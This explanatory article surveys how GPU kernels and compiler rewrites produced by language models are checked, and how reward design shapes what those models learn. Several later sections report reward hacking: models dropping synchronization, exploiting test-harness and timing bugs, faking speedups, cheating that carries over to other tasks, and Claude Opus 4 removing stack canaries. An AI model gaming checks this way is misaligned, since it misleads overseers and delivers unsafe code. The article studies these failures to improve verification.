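| Thread 0 stores and adds before thread 1 stores | 3 | 7 |
| Thread 1 stores and adds before thread 0 stores | 7 | 4 |

This is a data race: two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first. The remedy is a barrier between the two lines, where each thread waits until every thread in the block has arrived. (Barriers can cause errors of their own, such as barrier divergence, where some threads reach a barrier that others skip.)

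A test can easily miss this race. The threads of a warp tend to advance together, so both threads usually store their numbers before either adds them. And if buf still holds 3 and 4 from an earlier run on the same input, even a bad ordering gives the correct sum of 7.

The problem may appear only on later hardware or software. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) discusses a widely cited NVIDIA tutorial on summing arrays. The tutorial's three fastest versions leave out barriers because the threads of a warp used to run in lockstep. NVIDIA later dropped that behavior, so those versions now have data races.

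Barriers also take time, so removing one usually makes a kernel faster. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) lists removing necessary synchronization among common examples of reward hacking.

Parallel sums make checking harder still. To sum an array quickly, a kernel has each thread add up one part and then combines the partial sums. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding, so optimized kernels almost never match the original bit for bit, as Driscoll and colleagues note. A checker therefore has to allow some error or treat the arithmetic as exact.

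### Mirage's three levels

*Mirage* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a superoptimizer for tensor programs, which treats arithmetic as exact and ignores rounding error. TASO and PET choose among existing kernels, whereas Mirage also designs new ones. It represents a program as graphs at three levels: kernels that pass data through device memory, operations within a block that use shared memory, and operations within a thread that use registers. Mirage tries all graphs up to a certain size at the first two levels and uses fixed rules for the third.

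One of its results combines RMSNorm, a step in many language models that divides a row of numbers by their root mean square r, with the matrix multiplication that follows. For a row of two numbers and weights w1 and w2, the rearrangement is

(x1 / r) × w1 + (x2 / r) × w2 = (x1 × w1 + x2 × w2) / r.

With the division at the end, one kernel can add up the products and the squares needed for r in the same pass, without writing the divided row to device memory. This kernel was 1.9 times as fast as existing handwritten kernels on one NVIDIA GPU and 1.6 times as fast on a newer one.

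To limit the search, Mirage drops partial programs that seem unable to lead to the desired result. If the original computes X × Z + Y × Z, Mirage keeps a partial program that computes X + Y, because (X + Y) × Z gives the same result, but drops one that computes X × Y. With this pruning, the RMSNorm search took 28 seconds for blocks of up to 11 operations, while without it the search took more than ten hours even for blocks of up to seven. A pruning mistake can make Mirage miss a good program but not accept a wrong one, because Mirage checks correctness later.

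### Random tests over a finite field

Like PET, Mirage compares programs on random integers modulo a prime p. These integers form a finite field, so division works too. For example, 1 / 3 is 5 modulo 7, because 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

Suppose the original and the rewrite both compute polynomials of degree at most d, so that no term multiplies more than d inputs together. If the two polynomials differ, their difference h is a nonzero polynomial, and the test misses the error only if h happens to be zero at the random input. The probability of this is at most d / p:

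1. If h has one variable, it has at most d roots, so a random value is a root with probability at most d / p.
2. If h has more variables, let k be the highest power of x1 in h, and let c be the polynomial in the other variables that multiplies x1^k. The degree of c is at most d - k, so by the same argument with one variable fewer, c is zero with probability at most (d - k) / p.
3. If c is not zero, h is a polynomial of degree k in x1, so a random x1 makes it zero with probability at most k / p.
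4. The two probabilities add up to d / p.

For example, a faulty rewrite might replace (x + y)^2 with x^2 + y^2. The difference is 2xy, which is zero only if x or y is zero. With p = 227, the prime that Mirage uses, that happens for 453 of the 51,529 possible pairs (0.879%), just under the bound of 2/227 (0.881%).

Wu and colleagues chose such a small prime so that the tests run quickly on a GPU. For a product of three matrices, which has degree 3, the bound is 3/227, or about 1.3% per test. Mirage runs only one test per candidate, so among a million wrong candidates of this kind, the bound would allow about 13,000 to pass on average. PET's much larger prime would reduce that average to about 0.001.

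### What exponentials do to the guarantee

Many neural networks also use e^x, which has no direct counterpart in a finite field. Mirage replaces e with a number ω for which ω^q = 1 modulo p, where q is a second prime that divides p - 1. With p = 7 and q = 3, for instance, ω can be 2, because 2^3 = 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. The rule ω^a × ω^b = ω^(a+b) still holds, so rewrites that rely on it pass the test. A power of ω depends only on its exponent modulo q, so Mirage tracks each value modulo both primes.

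The guarantee is much weaker for programs with exponentials. If the difference between the programs has k exponential terms, a wrong rewrite passes one test with probability at most about 1 - 1/k, and the theorem requires d × k^4 < q. Mirage uses q = 113, which allows at most three exponential terms, since 4^4 is 256. But softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, has one exponential for every input. With a thousand terms, q would have to exceed a trillion, and reducing the error probability to one in a million would take roughly 14,000 tests.

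So for attention, the central operation in language models, Mirage's single test is a useful filter, but the theorem doesn't apply at these settings. Wu and colleagues had seen no incorrect program pass the test in practice, and they planned to add a final check of the best program that would carry the full guarantee.

The theorem covers operations that are linear in each input, such as matrix multiplication, along with division and at most one exponential on any path from input to output. It does not cover ReLU, for which the team built a separate checker that relies on user-supplied properties. After the test, Mirage chooses the memory layout and places the barriers, so mistakes in those steps go untested.

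### Two threads stand for all of them

GPUVerify, a project begun in 2011, checks kernels for races and barrier divergence but does not check whether their results are correct. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains its two main simplifications. A race involves exactly two threads, so GPUVerify analyzes an arbitrary pair and assumes little about the others. If barriers are the only form of synchronization, a kernel without races gives the same result whatever order its threads run in, so checking one order is enough.

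Suppose thread t writes buf[t] and then reads buf[t + 1] without a barrier between the two. The solver looks for two different threads i and j with i = j + 1, so that i writes the element j reads. Threads i = 1 and j = 0 are a counterexample. This one query covers all 523,776 pairs of threads in a block of 1,024.

To handle loops, GPUVerify generates many possible invariants and discards those it can't prove until it can prove the remaining ones together. *Implementing and Evaluating Candidate-Based Invariant Generation* (2016) describes the tool as sound, apart from bugs and some practical assumptions, but incomplete, so it can reject kernels that have no race. *GPUMC* (2025) presents a later tool that found the first race in each of its test applications within six minutes.

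### Volta compares formulas

Driscoll and colleagues built Volta, which checks whether two GPU kernels compute the same results. It works on PTX, the assembly-like language that NVIDIA's compiler produces from GPU code. Volta runs each kernel on symbols instead of numbers, so the results are formulas. It runs one thread at a time up to the next barrier and records every memory access. If it finds no race or deadlock, a theorem guarantees that running the threads in any other order would give the same formulas.

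Volta then compares the formulas for each output. The simplest softmax computes the first of two outputs as e^a / (e^a + e^b). Fast attention kernels subtract the larger input, m, from both inputs and compute e^(a-m) / (e^(a-m) + e^(b-m)). Multiplying the top and bottom by e^m shows that the two formulas are equal. The general-purpose solver Z3 failed on the attention kernels unless the two formulas were already identical, even with the rule for multiplying exponentials.

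Volta treats numbers as exact, so it would also accept replacing the second version with the first. In single precision, e^x overflows to infinity once x passes about 88.7, so for two inputs of 100 the first version divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN ("not a number") instead of 0.5. The subtraction in the second version prevents this, but a speed reward with an exact-arithmetic checker would encourage a model to remove it.

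Volta also works only on kernels with fixed tensor sizes, whose branches and memory addresses don't depend on the data. This rules out sorting, for example. To save time, it compares only the first thread block of each kernel and assumes that the others behave the same way. One of the AI-written kernels it verified computes a convolution with 302,500 output columns, in blocks of 128. The last block has only 36 columns, and checking the first block doesn't cover how the kernel handles them.

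### AI agents that write the proofs

Other tools have an AI agent write the proof and a separate program check it. In Chatterjee and colleagues' ProofWright, the agent adds annotations to code in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programs, and the verifier VerCors checks them. The annotations give each thread permission to access certain memory locations. Writing requires a permission of 1, and reading requires any fraction. The permissions for a location can't add up to more than 1, so no thread can write to a location that another thread is reading or writing.

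The agent also states the conditions under which the kernel is safe, such as a block size of exactly 256, and the proof holds only when they are met. To show that the results are correct, ProofWright proves that a mathematical description of the kernel is equivalent to the original program. A language model then translates this description into annotations.

The paper's example shows the risk in that last step. ReLU equals (x + |x|) / 2, and the agent proves this correctly, but the printed kernel computes x + |x| / 2, which gives 3 for an input of 2. The printed annotation leaves out the same parentheses, so VerCors would find that the kernel matches its annotation, although both are wrong. Chatterjee and colleagues checked the translations by hand, so this may be a misprint, but an automatic reward would not include that manual check.

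Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, use ordinary code for the translation instead, and reason about single-precision numbers rather than exact ones. Their tool rejected a ReLU kernel that returned -0 where the original returned +0, and a softmax kernel whose maximum function ignored NaN inputs. But the proofs fix the order of additions, so they would rule out many of the parallel sums that make kernels fast. The proofs also treat the kernel as a sequential program, and VerCors checks for races separately.

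*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can handle more complex kernels. The tool compares a kernel with its original in PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks. It first proves that the kernel has no races. An agent then divides the kernel into segments and proves in Lean that the divided version is equivalent to the kernel and computes what the PyTorch program does.

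The tools' results so far are:

| Tool | Kernels it accepts | Verified | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | PTX with fixed sizes and data-independent branches and addresses | all 26 equivalence checks, four of them on AI-written kernels | under 3 minutes each |
| ProofWright | CUDA; proves equivalence only if each thread computes one output | 74 of 100 safe, 14 of them also equivalent | about 3 minutes each |
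| Browne and colleagues | a small subset of CUDA | 22 of 30 with Claude Opus 5, 11 with GPT-5.6 Terra | about 18 and 28 minutes per problem |
| LARK | PTX, CUDA and AMD's HIP, without atomic or asynchronous operations | 10 of 12 simple, 5 of 5 combined and 9 of 10 production kernels | 107 million input tokens on average for the combined kernels |

("Safe" means free of races and invalid memory accesses. Three of Volta's checks compared a kernel with itself.)

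These numbers aren't directly comparable, because each team chose its own kernels. Zhang and colleagues also adapted the production kernels before verifying them, and most of these adaptations slightly changed the kernel's meaning, for example by treating a 64-bit index as 32-bit.

LARK rejected the tenth production kernel because one thread reads a value that another may be writing. The kernel never uses that value, so the race does no harm. ProofWright's main example of a race that testing missed is similar. A kernel written by GPT-4.1 lets several blocks process the same leftover numbers. In the printed code this can happen only if a block has one or two threads, and even then the blocks all write the same values. A simple, sound rule will reject such kernels, but a model can usually fix them when told where the race is.

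LARK treats numbers as exact and memory as unlimited, so a kernel it has proved correct may still write outside its output arrays. It also relies on an AI-written description of the PyTorch operations, which the team tested but did not prove correct.

### What most AI-written kernels get instead

Nobody has proved that a typical AI-written kernel is free of races, works at untested sizes, or keeps its rounding error within a limit on every input. Even a LARK proof does not establish the limit on rounding error.

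According to Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, most systems test a kernel on a few random inputs at one fixed size and accept outputs close to the original program's, commonly with an absolute and relative tolerance of 0.01. For softmax on 4,096 inputs between 0 and 1, a kernel that returns only zeros would pass, because every correct output is below 0.0007 and therefore within the tolerance of zero.

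Shah and Shrestha ran stricter tests on 2,638 AI-written kernels that another system had accepted, and 39.5% failed a check that involves no tolerance. Most of these failed the same test by returning an ordinary number where the original returned NaN or infinity. Many users would never supply inputs that cause this, though NaN can be a useful warning that something has gone wrong in training. Without that test, the failure rate is 8.7%, which includes kernels that gave different results on repeated runs or failed to run.

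Newer systems test more widely. *AutoKernel* (2026) describes a check that uses eight to ten input sizes, tests awkward sizes such as 1,023 and 4,097, and requires the outputs of three runs on the same input to match bit for bit. The repeated runs are meant to catch race conditions, but they miss any that resolve the same way in all three runs. They can also reject a correct kernel that adds numbers in an order that varies between runs.

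*RESOLVE* (2026) compares all of memory after each run, not just the output, so it can catch stray writes that a LARK proof would allow. It draws inputs from ten families, including ties and extreme values.

In Wiedemann and colleagues' search, a kernel that compiles but fails these tests scores 0.1, and one that passes scores between 0.5 and 1, depending on its speed. A kernel that is missing a barrier but passes by luck therefore gets full credit for the time it saves.

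Thorough tests take longer, so some systems reserve them for the best candidates. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) reports that each new best kernel in a run gets extra tests with unfamiliar sizes and extreme inputs. Of the kernels checked this way, 95.9% passed and 1.8% failed. Other kernels skip these tests during the run, so training a model on their scores would be risky.

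## Language models rewarded for faster code

A language model can do the search in a superoptimizer. Some developers only use the model to generate candidate programs, then check each one. Others also train the model with a reward for speed, so the rewards for earlier candidates affect what it writes later.

### Alive2's verdict in the reward

In *LLM-VeriOpt*, Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen-3B to do the work of InstCombine, LLVM's peephole optimizer. The model takes one function in unoptimized IR and rewrites it, and Alive2 then tries to prove the rewrite correct. They trained the model on 34,190 functions from the test suites of LLVM and GCC and held back another 4,386 for evaluation.

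The first reward was

r = t × (1 + a × (1 + m)) + b.

Here t is 1 if the answer has the required format, a is 1 if Alive2 proves the rewrite correct, and m is 1 if the rewrite is identical to InstCombine's. The last term, b, measures how closely the text resembles InstCombine's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. A correctly formatted answer therefore earns 1 + b without a proof and 2 + b with one, and an exact match earns 4. The model gets partial credit for resembling InstCombine's output, but resemblance alone can't earn an unproved rewrite more than a proved one.

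Once the model wrote mostly correct code, Fang and colleagues replaced this reward with one for speed. Let u be the estimated running time of the original divided by that of the rewrite:

r = min(1, (u - 1) / (U - 1))^γ if Alive2 proves the rewrite and u > 1, and 0 otherwise.

Returning the function unchanged earns nothing, and the reward stops rising at a speedup of U. γ is greater than 1, which favors large gains. With U = 3 and γ = 2, for example, a speedup of 2 earns 0.25 and a speedup of 3 earns 1.

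Before training, the model passed Alive2's check surprisingly often, but mostly by copying its input:

| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Proved correct and changed | 16.4% | 88.3% |
| Proved correct but unchanged | 56.8% | 1.5% |
| Found to be wrong | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Not valid IR | 21.1% | 3.0% |
| Undecided | 1.5% | 1.5% |

When Alive2 rejects a rewrite or can't decide, the system keeps the original. With this fallback, the model's code was 2.30 times as fast as the unoptimized code, compared with 2.39 for InstCombine. The model beat InstCombine on 20.1% of functions and lost on 22.6%.

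Some of those wins are less impressive than they seem. In one function, InstCombine left code that writes two zeros to memory and reads them back, while the model's version returned 0. Other LLVM passes routinely remove such memory accesses, so a fully optimizing compiler might have produced the same code. Fang and colleagues observed that the model seemed to have learned parts of those other passes.

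The speedups are also only estimates, made by adding up instruction latencies as in STOKE, and a proof doesn't make them more accurate. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026), which also checks a model's rewrites with Alive2, notes that the proof doesn't cover caching or branch prediction, so a verified change may be faster on one machine and slower on another.

Alive2 gave the wrong verdict on a couple of the test functions, probably because it checks loops only up to a fixed number of iterations. Fang and colleagues think such errors were rare because InstCombine makes no complex changes to loops and the reward didn't encourage any. A reward for faster loops would encourage such changes, making wrong verdicts more likely.

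One reward used partway through training could have encouraged mistakes. At that stage, the model wrote a first draft, predicted Alive2's verdict on it, and then wrote a final answer. A correct draft that the model recognized as correct earned a reward of 1. A wrong draft that it recognized as wrong earned between 0.5 and 1, depending on how well it predicted Alive2's error message. A deliberately wrong draft with a perfectly predicted message would have earned as much as a correct one. In practice, predicting the messages was harder than writing correct code, so the model moved toward correct drafts.

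### SuperCoder and the test gate

In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to speed up x86-64 assembly that gcc -O3 had already optimized. Their 8,072 programs come from programming competitions and average 130 lines of assembly, including loops. Alive2 can't check this code, and existing equivalence checkers for assembly couldn't handle it either, so the team used tests, about nine per program. The reward is the speedup if the rewrite passes every test, and 0 otherwise.

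The model sees the C source and GCC's assembly, but not the tests. On 200 held-out programs, training raised the share of rewrites that passed every test from 61.4% to 95.0%, and the average speedup from 1.10× to 1.46×. Generating eight rewrites per program and keeping the fastest that passed raised the speedup to 1.93×. The rewrites were tested but not proved equivalent to the original programs.

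At least three quarters of the model's answers ran at least 1.17 times as fast as the original. Unlike Ramasubramanian and colleagues' models, which were trained with a similar reward, it did not resort to copying. But it relied on the compiler's output. When the team gave it only the C source, it produced no code that compiled.

Wei and colleagues counted a failed rewrite as a speedup of 1 when computing the average, because a user could keep GCC's code instead. This makes the average a poor guide to correctness. When they added two worked examples to the prompt, the share of correct programs fell from 95.0% to 90.5%, but the average speedup rose to 1.59.

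The tests ran 96.2% of the lines and 87.3% of the branches in the evaluation programs. Code that passes them can still fail on values they didn't try. For example, a test with one positive number runs every line of the faulty shift that replaces x / 512 without exposing its errors on negative numbers.

Claude Opus 4, the strongest untrained model in the comparison, made another change that the tests could not detect. It removed the stack canary from roughly a quarter of its programs that passed the tests. A stack canary is a secret value that the compiler places next to a function's return address. The function checks the value before it returns and stops the program if something has overwritten it, which makes many attacks harder. Competition inputs never overflow a buffer, so removing the check saves a few instructions without causing any test to fail.

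A proof might not have caught the missing canary either, if it compared the rewrite with the C source. In C, writing past the end of a buffer is undefined behavior, so code without the canary is a valid refinement of the program. Only a comparison with GCC's assembly, where the check has a defined effect, would reveal the difference. Developers who want to keep such protections have to include them in what the rewrite must preserve.

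### Rewrites that pass the tests and fail the proof

In *LLM-Vectorizer*, Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024) measured how often tests miss errors. They asked GPT-4, without training it, to vectorize 149 short loops, which means rewriting them to process eight numbers at a time. They generated up to 100 versions of each loop and tested them on random arrays. For 125 of the loops, at least one version passed.

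Alive2 then checked the 125 loops that had passed the tests. It proved 57 correct, found 37 (about 30%) wrong, and could not decide on the other 31, some of which may also be wrong. The error rate is high partly because a hundred attempts give a faulty version many chances to pass. The tests were also simple, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes.

Not all 37 would fail in practice. In one of them, the original reads an element of array c only when a condition holds, while the vectorized version always reads eight elements of c and discards the ones it doesn't need. Alive2 rejects this because the extra reads may be undefined, but if all the arrays are fully initialized and equally long, both versions give the same results.

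Alive2 alone reached a verdict on only 43 of the 125 loops. Taneja and colleagues resolved another 46 by unrolling the original loop in the C source before calling Alive2, and five more by checking each array element separately.

The proofs rest on assumptions that can hide errors. The team assumed the number of iterations is a multiple of the vector width, so Alive2 does not check how the code handles leftover elements. One proved example starts from a loop that multiplies the first number in an array by 2, the second by 4, the third by 6 and so on, and stores the results in a second array.

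GPT-4's first version multiplied all of the first eight numbers by 2. The tests caught this error, and the second version fixed it. As printed, though, the second version only processes elements in full groups of eight. With ten elements, it never sets the last two, and with seven it does nothing. The proof is valid under its assumption about length, but a program that calls the function with a length that isn't a multiple of eight gets wrong results.

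The proved versions ran up to 9.4 times as fast as the code from GCC, Clang and Intel's compiler, but were often slower on loops that compilers vectorize easily. In one loop that GPT-4 sped up, each iteration changes a[i] and then reads a[i+1]. The compilers treated this as a dependence that prevented vectorization. GPT-4's version correctly loads the old values of both the a[i] and a[i+1] elements before writing anything, and runs about eight times as fast as GCC's.

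### Four rewrites, four rewards

Suppose a model rewrites a program in four ways. The first rewrite is correct and twice as fast, and Alive2 can prove it correct. The second is an unchanged copy. The third runs four times as fast and passes the tests, but it is wrong on a rare input. The fourth is correct and three times as fast, but Alive2 can't prove it correct.

GRPO, the training method that Fang and colleagues used, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. Answers above the average become more likely, and those below it less likely. The table shows each reward, with its distance from the average in parentheses:

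| Rewrite | Tests as gate | Proof as gate | Proof as gate, only gains count | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and fast | 2 (-0.5) | 2 (+1.25) | 1 (+0.75) | 3 (-0.5) |
| Correct and unchanged | 1 (-1.5) | 1 (+0.25) | 0 (-0.25) | 2 (-1.5) |
| Wrong but passes the tests | 4 (+1.5) | 0 (-0.75) | 0 (-0.25) | 5 (+1.5) |
| Correct but unprovable | 3 (+0.5) | 0 (-0.75) | 0 (-0.25) | 4 (+0.5) |

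The first two rewards equal the speedup if the rewrite passes the gate. The third subtracts 1 from the speedup, as Fang and colleagues' speed reward does, so only faster code gets a positive reward. The fourth is the share of tests passed if any fail, and 1 plus the speedup if all pass.

When tests decide whether a rewrite is accepted, training most strongly reinforces the wrong rewrite, whose error the tests miss. It also makes the correct, provable rewrite less likely, because that rewrite is slower than the group average.

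If a rewrite must be proved correct to be rewarded, correct and fast rewrites earn the most, but the model also learns to avoid correct code that the checker can't verify. *Compiler-Runtime Co-operative Chain of Verification for LLM-Based Code Optimization* (2026) describes this as a general limit of compilers that verify a model's changes, since limited verification leaves many of the changes unused. It proposes dividing verification between the compiler and checks made while the program runs.

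The unchanged copy also does slightly better in that column. If a rewrite succeeds with probability p and gives a speedup of s, it earns p × s on average, while copying reliably earns 1, so copying is better whenever p is below 1 / s. For a typical speedup of 1.5, rewrites must succeed more than two thirds of the time to beat copying. A weak model that starts below that rate learns to copy and then gets little practice at anything else.

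Giving no reward for unchanged code removes this incentive, but returning the code unchanged then earns no more than a wrong rewrite, so the model has no reason to leave code alone when it can't improve it. This does little harm if the same checker tests the model's output before the user receives it, as in Fang and colleagues' system, but it is risky if the model is later used without a checker. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* warns that fine-tuning a model to imitate an existing optimizer's output also encourages conservative changes.

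Partial credit has the same effect on training as the test gate here, since all four rewrites pass the tests. The two differ when every answer in a group fails, because only partial credit can still rank the answers. Fang and colleagues ran into this problem when they first trained their small model, because most of its attempts failed the proof.

Partial credit did not help SuperCoder. Wei and colleagues tried a reward that gave -1 for code that didn't compile, partial credit for passing some tests, and a speed bonus once all tests passed. The average speedup was 1.38, compared with 1.46 without partial credit. The margin of error on the 1.46 figure is 0.12, so this is weak evidence against partial credit, but it agrees with the larger drop in correctness that Chambon and colleagues found with an additive reward. SuperCoder's base model already passed the tests on most programs, so partial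 credit had less room to improve correctness than it would with a weaker model.

Chambon and colleagues also describe ways to reward speed without scoring it directly. Developers can choose demanding tests in advance and run them under a time limit, or derive the limit from a strong human solution. A program then passes only if it is correct and fast enough. But if the limit is too strict, every program fails and the model again has nothing to learn from.

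### Models that only propose

A language model can be useful without further training if a checker reviews everything it writes. *LPO* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used language models to look for peephole optimizations that LLVM misses, a job for which Souper used an SMT solver. LPO extracts short instruction sequences from code that LLVM has already optimized and asks a model for a better version. It runs the answer through LLVM's own optimizer, which catches syntax errors, and discards it if it shows no sign of improvement. It then runs Alive2, a slower correctness checker, on the answers that remain. If a check finds an error, LPO gives the model the error message or counterexample and lets it try once more.

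One example limits a number to the range from 0 to 255. The original code tests whether the number is negative, takes the smaller of the number and 255, then chooses between that result and 0. The model's version takes the larger of the number and 0, then the smaller of that result and 255, which needs one fewer instruction. Souper did not find this optimization because it does not support one of the instructions.

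Xu and colleagues tested LPO on 25 missed optimizations that people had reported to LLVM after the models' training data ended. With the best model, LPO found 21 of them in at least one of five runs and averaged 15.6 per run. Souper found 15 and Minotaur three. Over eleven months, LPO also found 62 new missed optimizations. LLVM's developers had fixed 13, confirmed another 28 and declined three. A proof shows that a change is correct, but the developers still have to decide whether it is worth having. For the same reason, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) pairs Alive2 with llvm-mca, which estimates whether a proved rule saves time.

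Researchers disagree about how much a model gains from counterexamples. Without feedback, LPO's average with its best model fell from 15.6 to 10.4. But slides that LLVM (2025) published for a talk on a similar tool report that sending Alive2's counterexamples back to the model "does not work, at all." LPO's feedback also includes syntax errors, which the model in the talk could fix, so fixing these may account for much of LPO's gain. The two teams also used different models and prompts. Unlike the solver in CEGIS, a language model can propose a program that fails on a counterexample it has already seen.

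AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, applies the same division of labor to whole algorithms. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes as deterministic code that runs each program and scores it. A language model proposes changes to programs that scored well. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only top-ranked correct programs go back into the database used to start the next round.

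*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey, lists compiler-generated code and matrix multiplication kernels among AlphaEvolve's targets. AlphaEvolve's method resembles STOKE's, but its edits come from a language model instead of being random. STOKE can also keep a wrong program for a while and repair it later, whereas AlphaEvolve's database admits only programs that its evaluator accepts. The evaluator's checks define what counts as correct, so a program that exploits a gap in them can enter the database, and programs derived from it can inherit the exploit.

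### What a superoptimizer could not do

Massalin's program and AlphaDev could only combine instructions from a fixed list, so their candidates could not open a file, change the tests or interfere with the clock. A language model writes ordinary code, and an agent may also run commands on the machine where the evaluation takes place, so the code might affect the checker and the timer.

Ye and colleagues cite GPU kernel-writing systems that exploited bugs in the test harness or weaknesses in how it measured time. In another system, an apparent sixfold speedup came from code that regenerated the test values instead of storing them. Wiedemann and colleagues cite false speedups of up to 50 times from incorrect kernels that passed their tests. A reward for speed would have ranked such kernels above almost any real improvement.

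More search can make the problem worse. *SpecBench* (2026) compared agents' scores with the real performance of their code. The score improved without a real gain in 73.8% of evaluations on GPU kernels and 46.8% on a second benchmark. The gap between score and performance widened as agents took more steps, apparently because they found most of the legitimate improvements early and increasingly relied on exploits later. STOKE was under similar pressure, but it could exploit only flaws in its 32 tests or its cost model.

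STOKE starts a new search for each piece of code, but reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so a trick that works on one task can appear on others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models that had learned to cheat in its training environment also cheated on two other sets of programming problems. They cheated less on the harder set, perhaps only because successful cheating was more difficult there.

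Even a model whose weights never change can start fitting its code to faulty tests as it revises. *COBALT* (2026) gave models feedback from test cases that were sometimes wrong. The models could not alter the tests, but many changed their programs to satisfy the wrong ones. An enumerator would do the same, because it has no description of what the program is for. A language model usually does, so it could in principle detect the conflict and keep the correct code.

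### Models that prove their own rewrites

A language model can also invent a different algorithm and write the proof that it works, which no earlier superoptimizer could do. The agent that Ye and colleagues tested, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, did this for a function that finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list. For the list 3, 1, 2, the answer is 2, because the longest increasing subsequence is 1, 2.

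The original function tries both taking and skipping each element, so it explores 2^n possibilities for an increasing list of n numbers. The agent's version works backward from the end and records the length of the longest increasing subsequence that starts at each position. For 3, 1, 2, it records 1 for the last number, 2 for the middle one and 1 for the first. Its number of steps grows with n^2 instead of 2^n, and it ran more than 4,400 times as fast in the benchmark.

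The proof was the hard part because the original version carries along the last number it took, whereas the new version looks up positions in a table. The agent connected the two with a lemma, a smaller theorem used in a larger proof. It states that for every remaining part of the list and every possible previous number, the table lookup gives the same answer as the original's recursion. The proof can then go through the list one element at a time.

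Gains this large were rare. Of the 189 functions, 38 became more than twice as fast and 71 more than 1.25 times as fast. The original functions also had plenty of room for improvement because they were written for clarity. One function found a square root by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the agent replaced that search with a library function.

In the complete programs that the team had translated into Lean, the agent's 92 proved rewrites made the rewritten functions 1.86 times as fast on average. The whole programs sped up much less, because they spend much of their time in code the agent didn't change.

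One drawback of proofs like Trivet's and LARK's is that they take far more computation than running a set of tests. Agents can save some of this computation by reusing lemmas. For example, in a translated JSON tool, a proof about validating strings relied on lemmas from an earlier rewrite.

Requiring proofs can also lead the agent to give up optimizations. A rewrite may be correct and fast but too hard to prove within the available budget, and the agent can't tell from a failed proof whether the code or the proof is wrong. It may then settle for a smaller change that is easier to prove.

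Lean programs are slow, so Ye and colleagues suggest writing the fast version in lower-level code, with explicit control over memory, and proving that it matches the Lean function.

A proof makes it safe to show the model the inputs used for timing. If tests were the only check, the model could store the expected answers. A proof that covers every input rules that out, so knowing the inputs can only help the model decide which cases to make fast. The model could also write conditional rewrites, such as one that handles only sorted lists and leaves other lists to the original code, though Ye and colleagues did not test this.

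The proof covers only the answer, so the timing needs separate safeguards. Ye and colleagues ran the original and the rewrite in alternating order over nine paired trials and compared the median times. But they gave a second attempt to the 54 functions that had not become faster, and 21 of the 156 reported improvements came from those retries. Any retry is another chance to mistake measurement noise for a gain, so the smallest of these speedups may not be real.
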